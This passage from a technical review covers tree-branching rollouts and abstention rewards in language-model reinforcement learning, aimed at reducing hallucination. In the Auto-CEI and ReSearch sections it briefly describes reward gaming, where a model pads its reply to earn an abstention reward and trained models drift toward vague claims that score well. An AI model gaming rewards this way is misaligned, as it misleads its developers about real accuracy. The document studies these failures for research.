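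The same calculation gives the advantage of each ending. After A, which has a value of 0.25, a right answer gets +0.75, a wrong one −1.25 and an abstention −0.25. After B, an abstention gets +0.75. Training would therefore discourage "I don't know" after the promising sentence and encourage it after the misleading one. Plain GRPO would give both abstentions the same advantage, +0.30.

The published methods use variations on this calculation. Hou, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *TreeRL*, compare each step both with the root of the tree and with its parent:

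$$R(s) = \frac{[V(s) - V(\text{root})] + [V(s) - V(\text{parent})]}{\sqrt{n(s)}}$$

V(s) is the value of step s, and n(s) is the number of finished answers that pass through it. Dividing by the square root of n(s) reduces the weight of early steps, which appear in many answers and would otherwise influence the update too strongly. With this formula, step A still gets +0.5 and step B still gets −0.5. Abstaining gets 0 after A and +1 after B.

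*TreeRPO* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) also sets a parent's value to the average of its children's, but it replaces the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. GRPO would give sibling values of 0.49, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.51 the same advantages as 0, 0, 1 and 1, although the differences in the first group are tiny. TreeRPO divides by μ(1 − μ) instead, where μ is the siblings' average value. This works for rewards between 0 and 1, but not for the rewards in the example, where μ is −0.25. The divisor is then negative, so the method would penalise step A and reinforce step B. A developer could avoid this by rescaling the rewards to 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer.

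### Why one ending per step is not enough

Eight independent rollouts would probably have eight differently worded openings, each with only one ending. If the endings in the table reflect the true probabilities and the system sampled only one ending from each step, A would score no higher than B 31% of the time.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO*, analyse this problem mathematically. In their setting, a model writes K different passages of reasoning, or thoughts, and then M answers from each thought. A thought's value is the average reward of its M answers, and GRPO's formula turns the K values into advantages. Increasing K gives a better estimate of the group's average, but it adds no information about any particular thought. As K grows, the variance of a thought's estimated advantage approaches

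$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{M\sigma_\pi^2}$$

where σ_s² is the variance in reward among answers that continue thought s, and σ_π² is the variance in true value among thoughts. Only a larger M can bring this limit towards zero.

For example, suppose half of all openings resemble A and half resemble B. The true advantage of A, divided by the standard deviation, is then +1. With four endings per opening, the typical error in the estimate is about 0.83, no matter how many openings the system samples. Sixteen endings per opening reduce it to about 0.41.

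Wang and colleagues tested this on mathematics, programming and several vision tasks, mainly with a 3-billion-parameter model. Training on four thoughts, with four answers per thought, matched or slightly outperformed training on sixteen thoughts with one answer each. It required much less computation because the model wrote only four passages of reasoning, and it produced fewer spikes in the size of the training updates.

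The derivation is an approximation for GRPO-style training without a value model, and it covers only how accurately the system scores the thoughts it has sampled. To recall a fact, the model must also find a useful thought. If one opening in ten brings up Gadsden, sixteen different openings have an 81% chance of including one that does, while four have a 34% chance. Using the whole budget on repeated endings could therefore produce very accurate scores for openings that all miss the fact.

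### Where to branch

A training system can sample only a few branches per question, so where it branches matters. The simplest rule is to branch at fixed intervals. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *TreePO*, and Yang and colleagues both divide the text into segments of a set maximum length and sample several continuations after each. The split points don't depend on the content, so a reply may be split in the middle of a name.

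TreeRPO's experiment used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, which sampled eight continuations at each of three levels, in segments of up to 384 tokens. After training, the model averaged 35.5% on four mathematics benchmarks, 2.9 points above GRPO, and its answers were 18.1% shorter. But a full tree contains 512 finished solutions, while GRPO had eight per problem, so the extra sampling could explain the whole improvement.

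#### Uncertain tokens

TreeRL first samples complete replies, then branches at the tokens the model gave the lowest probability. In the Gadsden example, it would branch before "Nicholas", which had a probability of 45%, rather than before "Trist", which is almost certain after "Nicholas". In the main experiment, TreeRL sampled six replies, chose two branching points in each and wrote two new endings from each point. This produced 30 replies using about as many tokens as 16 independent replies.

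With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, TreeRL averaged 44.5% on six mathematics and programming benchmarks, against 41.6% for ordinary training that used about the same compute for generation. When Hou and colleagues trained on only 16 of the 30 replies, TreeRL's average fell to 41.3% and the lead disappeared. Much of its advantage therefore seems to come from producing more training examples per token. Step credit also helps, since removing the comparison with the parent step lowered the full system's average by 1.3 points.

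*Lookahead Tree-Based Rollouts for Enhanced Trajectory-Level Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses branching only to make rollouts more varied. The system branches when more than one next token is plausible, continues each branch for a fixed number of tokens, and drops any branch that still closely resembles its parent. This raised single-attempt accuracy on mathematics and number puzzles by an average of 4.2 points. The similarity test compares tokens, so in a short factual reply it might drop a branch that differs only in the name, even though the name determines whether the answer is correct.

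#### Shifts in the expected answer

A token can be uncertain without affecting the answer. A model may hesitate between "bought" and "purchased", and branching there would only produce two versions of the same reply. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), a paper from September by researchers at Salesforce and elsewhere, proposes looking for changes in the expected answer instead. After the model finishes a solution, the system goes back to as many as 16 line breaks, adds a phrase such as "So the final answer is", and records the model's probabilities for the next token. It then measures the difference between consecutive sets of probabilities, p and q, by their Jensen–Shannon divergence:

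$$\text{JS}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \frac{p+q}{2}$$

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The result is 0 if nothing changed and at most 0.69. Suppose the model initially gives Trist 55%, Gadsden 35% and other answers 10%. If a sentence about the Gadsden Purchase changes these to 10%, 85% and 5%, the result is 0.14. If a sentence about the border moves two percentage points from Trist to Gadsden, the result is less than 0.001. The system branches just before the sentence with the largest change, so that the new rollouts replace that sentence.

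The experiments used the same tree for every rule, with four initial solutions and two new endings from each, and changed only the branching points. A second version of the method estimates the change from the model's internal layers. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Model and task | Midpoint | Uncertain text | Answer probe | Internal layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, mathematics | 19.5 | 20.7 | 23.3 | 22.2 |
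| OLMo 3 7B, programming | 31.0 | 29.0 | 34.9 | 31.5 |
| Nemotron 9B, mathematics | 40.9 | 40.0 | 45.1 | 45.1 |
| Nemotron 9B, programming | 64.5 | 62.9 | 64.0 | 62.8 |
| Qwen3 4B, mathematics | 28.6 | 28.7 | 28.7 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3 4B, programming | 31.8 | 31.7 | 32.2 | 31.4 |

One of the two belief-based rules came first in five of the six comparisons, but by more than a point in only three. Each score comes from the checkpoint with the best average on these same tests, which tends to inflate the scores. For Qwen, the gains were small partly because siblings gave the same final answer 63% of the time after training, compared with about 5% before, and the model learns little from even a well-placed branch if every ending agrees.

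The probe adds only about 1% to the computation in mathematics and less than 5% in programming. If it gets the point where the answer changed wrong, a branch is wasted, but the reward is still accurate because credit comes from checked answers. This rule seems well suited to factual questions, since a short probe can pick up a name or date. But it won't help if the model would answer "Trist" throughout.

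#### Expected benefit to the update

Khomich, Hermansson and Hakimi (2026), in *EPIG-Tree*, choose branches by how much they should improve the estimate of the training update, or gradient, for their cost. They separate two sources of error: not having compared enough alternative steps, and not having sampled enough endings from a given step. New branches reduce the former and repeated endings the latter. The best number of endings from a step follows the rule

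$$n \propto \frac{w\,\lVert\nabla\log\pi\rVert\,\sigma}{\sqrt{c}}$$

where w is the weight of the step in training, the gradient term measures how strongly the step affects the model's parameters, σ is the spread of rewards among its endings, and c is the cost of each ending. Doubling the spread doubles the number of endings, while making them four times as expensive halves it. The choice between "bought" and "purchased" would get few branches, because it makes no difference to the expected reward.

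The clearest language-model result comes from the word game Wordle. After 300 updates, a 1.7-billion-parameter model won 85.0% of games with this method, 82.5% with branching at uncertain tokens, 80.5% with evenly spread branches and 79.0% with ordinary GRPO. Each figure averages only two training runs. On mathematics, training on trees outperformed GRPO, but the differences between branching rules were no larger than the noise. Khomich and colleagues also found a programming error that had applied the advantages to the wrong tokens. Fixing it raised their method's accuracy on one mathematics set from 54.7% to 78.1%, a much larger gain than any branching rule produced.

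### The cost of trees and the lack of factual tests

Trees can save computation because the model needs to process a shared opening only once. The conference version of *TreePO* reports cutting GPU hours for sampling by 22% to 43%. But using fewer tokens does not always make sampling faster. TreeRL was about twice as slow as independent sampling because the system had to finish the initial replies before it could choose where to branch. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) found the same kind of delay even when it compared methods at equal numbers of generated tokens.

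Gains at equal budgets can also be small. *TreeAdv* (2026) raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on olympiad-level problems from 60.55% to 61.99%. But the trained model also used about 23% fewer tokens per solution, which may be the more valuable result.

Like an ordinary GRPO group, a tree gives no training signal when every finished answer gets the same reward. *CATPO* (2026) tries to fix this by using critiques to repair the tree. Rewarding abstention would also help, provided at least one branch abstains.

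TreeRL and TreeRPO rewarded only correctness, while the belief-shift method also applied a light penalty to overlong answers. Nearly all tests of these methods used mathematics or programming problems. *TRACE* (2026) is closer to factual question answering because it also trains on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. But the model answers those questions from supporting documents, which is still different from recalling an obscure name.

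The results may not carry over to factual recall. A long mathematical solution has many steps that training could reward or penalize separately, while a short factual reply may depend on a single name. For such a reply, a tree offers little more than sampling several independent answers, though the extra branches take little compute. A tree should help more when the model reasons before answering, for instance by recalling the name of a treaty and then the people who signed it.

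### Using a tree to reduce hallucination in image descriptions

The closest experiment on hallucination involves vision-language models, which take an image and a question and reply in text. *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces OSCAR, a system that uses Monte Carlo tree search to create training data for LLaVA-1.5, an open model.

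OSCAR is based on the observation that the model can often recognise its own mistakes. For example, LLaVA described a clock on a wall that had none, but answered "No" when asked whether the image contained a clock. Asking the model about each hallucinated object, and deleting those it then said were absent, reduced the share of descriptions with a hallucinated object from 49.0% to 36.0% without any training. This test checked only objects already known to be hallucinated, so it doesn't show how many real objects the model would have said were absent.

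Each node in OSCAR's tree is a sentence. The score of a sentence has two parts:

- The model estimates the probability that the sentence mentions no absent objects.
- The model completes the description, and a program compares its objects with the correct list for that image. If any object is missing from the list, this part is 0. Otherwise, the model rates the description's consistency, fluency and lack of repetition from 0 to 10, and the system divides the rating by 10.

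The search passes these scores back up the tree. OSCAR then pairs the best complete description with the worst, and sentences on the best path with their worst siblings. It trains the model on these pairs using DPO and repeats the process three times, with 120,000 pairs in each round.

| Model | Descriptions with a hallucinated object | Objects in the image that the model mentions |
|---|---|---|
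| LLaVA 7B, original | 49.0% | 49.6% |
| LLaVA 7B, OSCAR | 27.6% | 45.7% |
| LLaVA 13B, original | 44.8% | 50.9% |
| LLaVA 13B, OSCAR | 5.4% | 47.6% |

The two columns come from different benchmarks. Hallucination fell a great deal, especially in the larger model, but the number of real objects mentioned also fell slightly. The system has no option to abstain, but leaving out a doubtful object has a similar effect.

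It is less clear how much the tree contributed. Chen, Yang and colleagues tested parts of the system on the smaller model, using one round of training:

| Part of the system | Descriptions with a hallucinated object |
|---|---|
| Sentence score, no tree search | 46.7% |
| Sentence score with tree search | 45.6% |
| Full-description score with tree search | 44.0% |
| Both scores with tree search | 32.0% |

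The paper credits tree search with the drop from 46.7% to 32.0%, but that comparison also adds the full-description score. Adding the search alone changed the result by only 1.1 points. The paper has no test that uses both scores without a tree. A version that built its pairs with beam search, a simpler method that keeps the highest-ranked partial texts, reached 38.4%, but its only reward was the hallucination check. OSCAR also relied on correct object lists during training, so the model did not entirely supervise itself.

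Another experiment in the paper supports training a model on its own samples. Training LLaVA on 10,000 descriptions by a stronger model raised the share of hallucinated replies on one benchmark from 31.2% to 62.7%. The stronger model had described details that LLaVA couldn't detect, so LLaVA learned to invent details. Training it instead on 10,000 of OSCAR's preferred descriptions lowered the share to 15.4%. This resembles Kang and colleagues' finding that a reward model trained on unfamiliar facts learns to give high scores to made-up claims.

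### DeepSeek's attempt at Monte Carlo tree search

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on a reasoning model it trained by reinforcement learning, describes an earlier attempt to use Monte Carlo tree search. The team had the model tag its reasoning steps and used the search to find answers to training questions. A value model, which predicts the score of an unfinished text, guided the search at each step.

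The report gives two main reasons why this did not work well. Text offers far more possible continuations than chess offers moves, so the search can cover only a tiny fraction of them. The search also relies on the value model at every step, so errors in that model misdirect it. The team concluded that the search could improve answers when paired with a pre-trained value model, but that using it repeatedly to improve the language model remained very difficult.

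The newer methods, TreeRL and belief-shift branching, avoid part of this problem. They branch at only a few points and estimate values from finished answers, so they need no value model. Hou and colleagues' results also support DeepSeek's criticism of standard Monte Carlo tree search. With the same number of tokens, it found a correct answer less often than independent sampling did, while TreeRL's simpler tree found one more often. DeepSeek's failure is therefore evidence against one way of building the tree, but not against all training on branches. *DeepSearch* (2025) still applies Monte Carlo tree search to training with checkable rewards.

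### Text has no perfect simulator

People in forum discussions have raised a broader objection to the comparison with game-playing programs. AlphaGo could search usefully because it had a perfect simulator of Go. The rules determine the position after every move and the winner at the end, so searching more of the game tree reveals more about the game. A language model has no such simulator of the world. Searching its own text can reveal only information the model already contains, and repeated training on its own output tends to stop helping after two or three rounds.

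The objection combines two things that a simulator provides, the next position and the final result. The next position is easy to determine in text because adding a sentence to a reply gives the new reply exactly. A system can also return to any unfinished reply and continue it. VinePPO, an earlier method covered in the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), does this only to estimate the value of intermediate steps. For determining the final result, text usually has no equivalent to the rules of Go. An answer key can supply the result for some training questions, but elsewhere the search depends on an imperfect scorer.

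The limit on new knowledge matters less for this proposal than for a system meant to discover facts, because training on branches only has to make stored facts easier to reach and teach the model to recognize when it lacks a fact. OSCAR's results fit the expectation of diminishing returns, even though its training used correct object lists. In the 7-billion-parameter model, hallucination fell by 17.0 points in the first round, 3.4 in the second and 1.0 in the third.

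### Models may not use the lookahead they write

In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt that training a model on trees will teach it to look ahead by itself. They had 27 models play four-in-a-row, a game in which players try to line up four pieces on a 4-by-9 board. For the 14 models whose full reasoning was available, they used GPT-5 to turn 9,696 passages of reasoning into trees of the moves each model had considered.

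They then compared several rules for predicting the model's choice from its tree. One rule evaluated only the positions immediately after the model's possible moves. Another also considered all the later moves in the tree, assuming that each player would choose the best reply. The first rule predicted the choices better than the second for every model analysed. When only one of the two was right, it was the first rule 1,236 times and the second 512 times. Models that considered more initial moves tended to win more often, but once the researchers accounted for this, looking further ahead made no measurable difference.

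To test whether the reasoning caused the choice, they deleted parts of the reasoning and had three of the models choose again. Deleting everything about the chosen move, along with the final decision, changed the choice in 32% to 60% of cases. Restoring only the paragraphs about the move and its immediate consequences lowered that rate to between 2.5% and 4.5%. Restoring the deeper analysis as well changed it by at most another 2.1 percentage points, so the models made almost no use of the later moves they had written out.

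This finding applies to a single game and to lookahead that a model writes within one passage of reasoning. In tree training, a program calculates the value of each early step from the finished answers that follow it, so later results affect the update whether or not the model would have used them. A trained model could then choose a better first sentence without looking ahead, much as an experienced player recognises a good move. Chen, Li and colleagues suggest explicitly rewarding the use of deep lookahead. Sibling credit does not do that, because it rewards a good step however the model arrived at it.

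## Combining search ahead with abstention

The full proposal needs a tree of continuations, a scorer, a reward for "I don't know" and a model trained on the results. The tree-training methods for mathematics and programming reward only correct answers, while methods such as TruthRL reward abstention but sample each answer independently. Three published systems combine more of these parts, but none has all four.

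### ReSearch: drafting, checking and abstaining

Piché, Milios and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can learn self-restraint through iterative self-reflection*, trained small models to write biographies and descriptions of historical events from memory. Their procedure, ReSearch, has the model produce its own training examples in rounds:

1. The model writes several drafts about a subject.
2. It splits the drafts into separate claims. It then rates from 0 to 100 how well each claim agrees with random sentences from its drafts. The average rating serves as the probability that the claim is true.
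3. It puts the most probable claims into a new prompt and writes new drafts from them.

In a 2024 version of the work, Piché and colleagues generally used two rounds. At the end, the system adds a sentence that declines to answer to the pile of drafts, and ranks everything by this score:

$$R = T - \lambda F, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

T is the number of true claims, F is the number of false ones, and ρ is a target accuracy that the developer chooses. Declining scores 0. The formula for λ ensures that a draft whose accuracy equals the target also scores 0, which applies the answer threshold to a whole text. The model can't count true claims while it searches, so it estimates the score from its own probabilities.

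Suppose one draft has seven true claims and three false ones, and another has only three claims, all true. With a target of 50%, λ is 1, so the longer draft scores 4 and the shorter one scores 3. With a target of 80%, λ is 4, and the longer draft scores −5, which is worse than declining, while the shorter one still scores 3. Earlier work ranked drafts by the percentage of true claims. That method would rank the shorter draft higher at any target, and would rate a draft with a single safe claim as highly as one with a hundred true claims.

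Piché and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on the ranked drafts in three ways: supervised training on the best draft, DPO on the best and worst drafts, and RLOO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each sample with the average of the others. A larger model with access to Wikipedia judged the results on 800 test subjects for each task. The table gives the RLOO results with a target of 50%. The "accuracy search" column shows results for a similar system that ranks drafts by percentage of true claims. The numbers of true and false claims are averages per subject, calculated from the published totals and scores.

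| Model and task | Untrained: true / false / abstained | Accuracy search: true / false / abstained | ReSearch: true / false / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, biographies | 6.2 / 7.3 / 1% | 1.7 / 0.2 / 85% | 6.8 / 0.6 / 50% |
| Llama, history | 5.3 / 9.3 / 0% | 3.4 / 2.5 / 56% | 5.4 / 3.4 / 35% |
| Mistral, biographies | 4.1 / 9.2 / 1% | 1.7 / 0.6 / 80% | 2.9 / 0.4 / 71% |
| Mistral, history | 4.0 / 9.2 / 0% | 2.5 / 1.9 / 61% | 2.9 / 1.3 / 56% |

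False claims fell by 64–96%. Llama made about as many true claims as before, even though it declined to write half of the biographies. Mistral made over a quarter fewer true claims.

Some of this improvement came from vagueness. Untrained Mistral dated the Battle of Delaware Bay to May 1652 and placed it in the Anglo-Dutch Wars. After DPO training on ReSearch drafts, it wrote only that British and American forces fought the battle during the American Revolutionary War, which is more accurate but less detailed. Vague claims score higher because they are consistent with more drafts. Models trained with DPO or RLOO usually wrote even vaguer text than the search had selected.

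Piché and colleagues also tested the models on 30 invented people or events for each task. Most of the trained models usually declined, but the same problem showed up with Llama on invented events. It always declined after supervised training but seldom did after DPO or RLOO, perhaps because those methods pushed it further towards claims vague enough to score well.

On the biography task with Llama, the model trained with RLOO wrote only one reply but scored 6.24, compared with 4.37 for the full ReSearch procedure run at answering time. Training can therefore preserve the benefit of a search without repeating the search for each answer. On the history task with Mistral, running the search still did slightly better than any of the trained models.

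ReSearch also provides some evidence that the structure of a search matters, since adding rounds raised the score but sampling more drafts in a single round did not. The extra rounds used fewer tokens because the model repeated claims it had already checked and the system could reuse the ratings. But ReSearch starts each draft from the beginning instead of building a tree, and the new prompt mixes claims from many earlier drafts, so the procedure can't measure which opening led to an error.

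### Auto-CEI: reasoning longer before giving up

*Automatic Curriculum Expert Iteration for Reliable LLM Reasoning* (Zhao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) combined sampling and abstention for problems that take many steps. Errors accumulate over these steps, so if each step has a 95% chance of being right, a 20-step solution has only a 36% chance. Zhao and colleagues wanted the model to abstain on problems beyond its ability, but only after a serious attempt.

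Auto-CEI starts with a model trained on worked solutions. The model answers the training questions, and Auto-CEI adds an admission of doubt to the end of each wrong answer. Training on these examples produces a model that declines to answer often, usually too often.

Expert iteration then improves the model. The model samples several solutions to each question, and the system resamples from them, favouring those with higher rewards. The system combines the original and resampled solutions, removes wrong answers that express no doubt, and trains the model to imitate the rest. The process repeats until performance stops improving.

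A right answer earns 1 and a confident wrong answer earns −1. The reward for declining depends on n, the number of reasoning steps the model wrote first:

$$r_{\text{decline}} = \frac{1-e^{-c_2(n-c_1)}}{1+e^{-c_2(n-c_1)}}$$

Declining after c₁ steps earns nothing. Declining sooner costs points, and declining later earns them. At first, c₁ is the average length of the model's solutions, and c₂ is set so that declining two standard deviations later earns 0.9. For an average of 10 steps and a standard deviation of 3, the rewards are:

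| Steps before declining | Reward with c₁ = 10 | Reward with c₁ = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | −0.63 | −0.84 |
| 10 | 0 | −0.45 |
| 13 | +0.63 | +0.24 |
| 16 | +0.90 | +0.75 |

The curriculum is the gradual change in c₁. After each run of expert iteration, the system moves c₁ by at most half a step, trains again, and keeps going while the following measure improves:

$$f = (1-w)\times\text{selective accuracy} + w\times(1-\text{abstention rate})$$

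The weight w was 0.2 in the main experiment, which favours accuracy over answering more questions.

Zhao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on logic puzzles with conflicting rules (BoardgameQA), competition mathematics (MATH) and a block-stacking puzzle (Blocksworld). They compared Auto-CEI with expert iteration on correct answers alone, and with that expert iteration followed by R-Tuning, which teaches the model to express doubt after its mistakes. The table gives the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

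| Training | BoardgameQA: right / wrong / abstained | MATH: right / wrong / abstained | Blocksworld: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions only | 60.2 / 39.8 / 0 | 38.7 / 61.3 / 0 | 52.0 / 48.0 / 0 |
| Expert iteration | 67.8 / 32.2 / 0 | 42.0 / 58.0 / 0 | 71.0 / 29.0 / 0 |
| Expert iteration, then R-Tuning | 57.8 / 13.8 / 28.5 | 29.6 / 23.4 / 47.0 | 67.9 / 4.4 / 27.7 |
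| Auto-CEI | 59.7 / 10.9 / 29.4 | 35.6 / 28.4 / 36.1 | 74.8 / 6.9 / 18.3 |

On Blocksworld, Auto-CEI gave more right answers than expert iteration alone and less than a quarter as many wrong ones. On BoardgameQA and MATH, it gave 6 to 8 percentage points fewer right answers but also 21 to 30 points fewer wrong ones.

Its lead over expert iteration followed by R-Tuning is less clear. It gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones on BoardgameQA, but more of both on the other two tasks. Compared with keeping c₁ fixed, the curriculum also increased both, adding 3.6 to 8.4 points of right answers and 1.5 to 3.4 points of wrong ones, mostly by making the model answer more often.

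Zhao and colleagues describe Auto-CEI's sampling as guiding wrong paths back on track. It does this only indirectly, because the algorithm starts every solution from the question and never returns to the step before a mistake to try another continuation. Auto-CEI therefore has no tree either, but it does have a reliable scorer, a reward for abstaining and a trained policy.

The length rule would be hard to adapt to factual recall. A long attempt at a planning problem suggests the problem is difficult, but recalling an obscure birthday takes no more steps than recalling a famous one. A model could collect the reward by padding its reply before saying "I don't know". Zhao and colleagues found that even on reasoning problems, the model sometimes abstained after reaching the right answer.

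### Stopping when an answer is no longer promising

The third system leaves the language model unchanged. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) estimate at every token how likely the unfinished reply is to end in a right answer. A right answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and abstaining earns a fixed amount *a* between 0 and 1, so this probability is the value of the text so far. Under their rule, called dynamic value-thresholding, the system stops and abstains as soon as that value falls below *a*.

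Suppose half of a model's replies have openings that lead to a right answer 60% of the time, and the other half have openings that do so 10% of the time. A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and abstaining earns 0.3. Always answering earns 0.35 on average, which is more than abstaining, so a system that judges only the question would let the model answer. Value-thresholding continues the good openings and replaces the bad ones with abstentions, which earns 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45 on average.

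If the values are exactly right, the rule can't do worse than always answering, because it stops only where the expected reward is below a, and it gets a reward of a instead. Everywhere else, the model continues as usual.

#### When waiting is better

Suppose the system abstains whenever the expected reward for continuing to the end is lower than the reward for abstaining, a. This rule can stop a reply too soon. For example, the next sentence might have a 25% chance of recalling a useful fact. If it does, the chance of a right answer rises to 80%, and otherwise it falls to zero. The expected reward for continuing to the end is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, so with a = 0.3 the system abstains and earns 0.30. Writing one more sentence, and abstaining only if the fact doesn't appear, would earn an average of 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.425. The rule leaves out this option because it compares abstaining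 now only with continuing to the end.

Davidov and colleagues call this the option value of waiting. They prove that, compared with a single decision at token k, value-thresholding can lose at most

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}\{\tau<k\}\,\max(V_{k-1}-a,\,0)\right]$$

Here τ is the position where the rule stops, and Vₖ₋₁ is the value the text would have had just before token k if the model had continued. The bold 1 is an indicator that counts only replies the rule stopped before token k. In the example, the loss is 0.25 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.125, which is the difference between 0.425 and 0.30. The loss is zero if bad openings never recover.

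Because the reward doesn't penalize computation, a system with perfect value estimates would never get a lower reward by waiting until just before the reply ends to decide whether to abstain. Stopping earlier saves tokens, but the formula doesn't include that benefit. The paper also proves that the rule is optimal among all abstention policies, but only for a model that already gives the best possible answer to every question. For such a model, later text adds no information about its chances of answering correctly.

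#### Learning the value with a probe

Sampling many endings from every token would be far too expensive, so Davidov and colleagues trained a two-layer probe on the model's activations. They had the model write complete solutions and checked each final answer. Every unfinished portion of a solution then got the same label, 1 if the final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The probe's training loss for one position is

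$$\ell = -r\log\hat{V} - (1-r)\log(1-\hat{V})$$

where r is the label and V̂ is the probe's estimate. If 30% of the solutions that pass through a certain state succeed, the average loss is lowest when the estimate is 0.3. The probe can therefore learn chances of success from solutions that each had only one ending, provided the activations contain the necessary information.

*Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) gets training labels another way, by sampling several answers from each state of evidence and using the share that are right as the target for the model's stated confidence. When the true chance of a right answer is 50%, the share from eight samples is typically off by about 18 percentage points, compared with 50 points for one sample. The endings in a rollout tree could supply such labels without generating more answers.

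#### Results and a reversed claim

Davidov and colleagues tested two small models, Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on grade-school problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (OlympiadBench). The other methods decided once, either before the model started or after a fixed number of tokens. These are the selective accuracies on OlympiadBench when each system abstained on 90% of the problems:

| Model | Always answering | Best decision before starting | Best decision at a fixed point | Value-thresholding |
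|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 16% | 34% | 33% | 64% |
| Qwen | 43% | 69% | 75% | 91% |

These differences are large, but abstaining on 90% of problems also discards many right answers. Out of 100 problems, Phi-3 gave 6.4 right answers instead of 16, and Qwen gave 9.1 instead of 43. On GSM8K, where both models already answered almost 90% of problems correctly, abstaining on 10% raised selective accuracy to 92%.

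The experiments didn't include a method that scores the complete reply before deciding whether to show it. Davidov and colleagues chose tasks in which a program can check the final answer, so the remaining problem in those tasks is saving computation. Factual questions have no such checker in everyday use, so scoring the finished reply would be the natural comparison for them.

A higher abstention reward gives higher selective accuracy, although the paper twice states the opposite. The system abstains when the value falls below the reward, so a lower reward means fewer abstentions and more weak answers. In the example with two kinds of opening, selective accuracy is 60% with a reward of 0.3, which makes the system abstain on the bad openings, and 35% with a reward of 0.05, which makes it abstain on neither kind. The paper's results also show selective accuracy rising as the system abstains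 more.

A probe trained on one mathematics set worked nearly as well on the other. Davidov and colleagues also tested toxicity, and when the system abstained on 30% of prompts, 100% of the replies it kept were non-toxic. They didn't test factual recall. Other work suggests that the value of unfinished text is sometimes hard to predict. *Divergent Paths* (2026) used a predictor to stop AI agents partway through their tasks when the outcome looked nearly certain. At a 90% confidence threshold, its predictions for the stopped runs were right 84% of the time on one benchmark and 90% on another. On a third, AgentClinic, which simulates medical consultations, it did little better than chance at any threshold.

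Value-thresholding keeps its stopping rule outside the language model. *CaRT* (2025) instead trains the model to decide when to stop gathering information. It uses pairs of nearly identical conversations or solutions, only one of which is appropriate to stop in, and trains the model to explain its decision. This improved success rates in medical diagnosis and mathematics compared with other fine-tuning methods. But the model learns to stop when it is ready to answer, not when it should abstain.

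### Which parts each system has

The table compares these systems with the closest ones from earlier sections. A system counts as having a tree only if it tries several continuations of the same unfinished reply.

| System | Tree | Scorer | Reward for abstaining | Trains the answering model | Tested on factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReSearch | No | Agreement among drafts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
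| Auto-CEI | No | Known answers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Value-thresholding | No | Probe | Yes | No | No |
| HaluSearch | Yes | Reward model | No | No | Yes |
| OSCAR | Yes | Self-check and object lists | No | Yes | No, image descriptions |
| TreeRL | Yes | Known answers | No | Yes | No |
| KARL | No | Known answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No published system appears to combine searching ahead with learning to abstain on factual questions. The newest tree methods leave out abstention. *Branching Policy Optimization* (2026) replaces GRPO's independent rollouts with one tree per task and compares siblings at each branching point, but it trains agents to complete tasks and has no reward for abstaining. *Reasoning Matters* (2026) uses Monte Carlo tree search to build training examples meant to reduce hallucination in models that reason about images, but it searches only for reasoning that fits the image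 and ends in a correct answer. The search agents of Zhang and colleagues do learn when to refuse, but from separate attempts rather than from a tree.

### An experiment that would test the whole proposal

In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (October 2026), Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues compared ways to make Qwen3-14B abstain on factual questions. They used reinforcement learning to train the model to abstain in four ways. Separately, they left the model frozen and trained a selector, a copy of the model with a small set of added parameters, to predict whether each answer was right. The system showed an answer only if the predicted chance that it was right was above a threshold.

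Both approaches were compared with a low-compute filter that asks the original model whether its answer is true and adjusts the result to match observed frequencies. On TriviaQA, averaged over thresholds of 65% and 85%, the selector answered 30.9% of questions, compared with 20.2% for the filter, and the error rate among its answers was 14.5%, compared with 23.0%. As a share of all questions, correct answers rose from about 16% to 26%, while wrong answers stayed between 4% and 5%. The reinforcement learning variants showed no consistent gains.

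Each reinforcement learning run used only 504 questions, while the selector learned from 2,000, so that result doesn't show that training a model to abstain fails in general. But it does mean that the full proposal has to beat a frozen model with a good checker, as well as an untrained model.

The central test would train four versions of one model on the same factual questions:

| Version | Rollouts | Reward: right / wrong / abstain |
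|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Independent | 1 / 0 / 0 |
| Abstention alone | Independent | 1 / −1 / 0 |
| Tree alone | Branching | 1 / 0 / 0 |
| Full proposal | Branching | 1 / −1 / 0 |

If the tree helps, the full proposal should give more right answers than abstention alone at the same rate of wrong answers. Comparing that gain with the one from adding a tree to ordinary training would show whether the tree helps more when combined with abstention. Two more systems would use the frozen model, one with tree search and an abstention threshold, and the other with Terven and colleagues' selector. Repeating the test with a penalty of 3 would test whether the results depend on one threshold.

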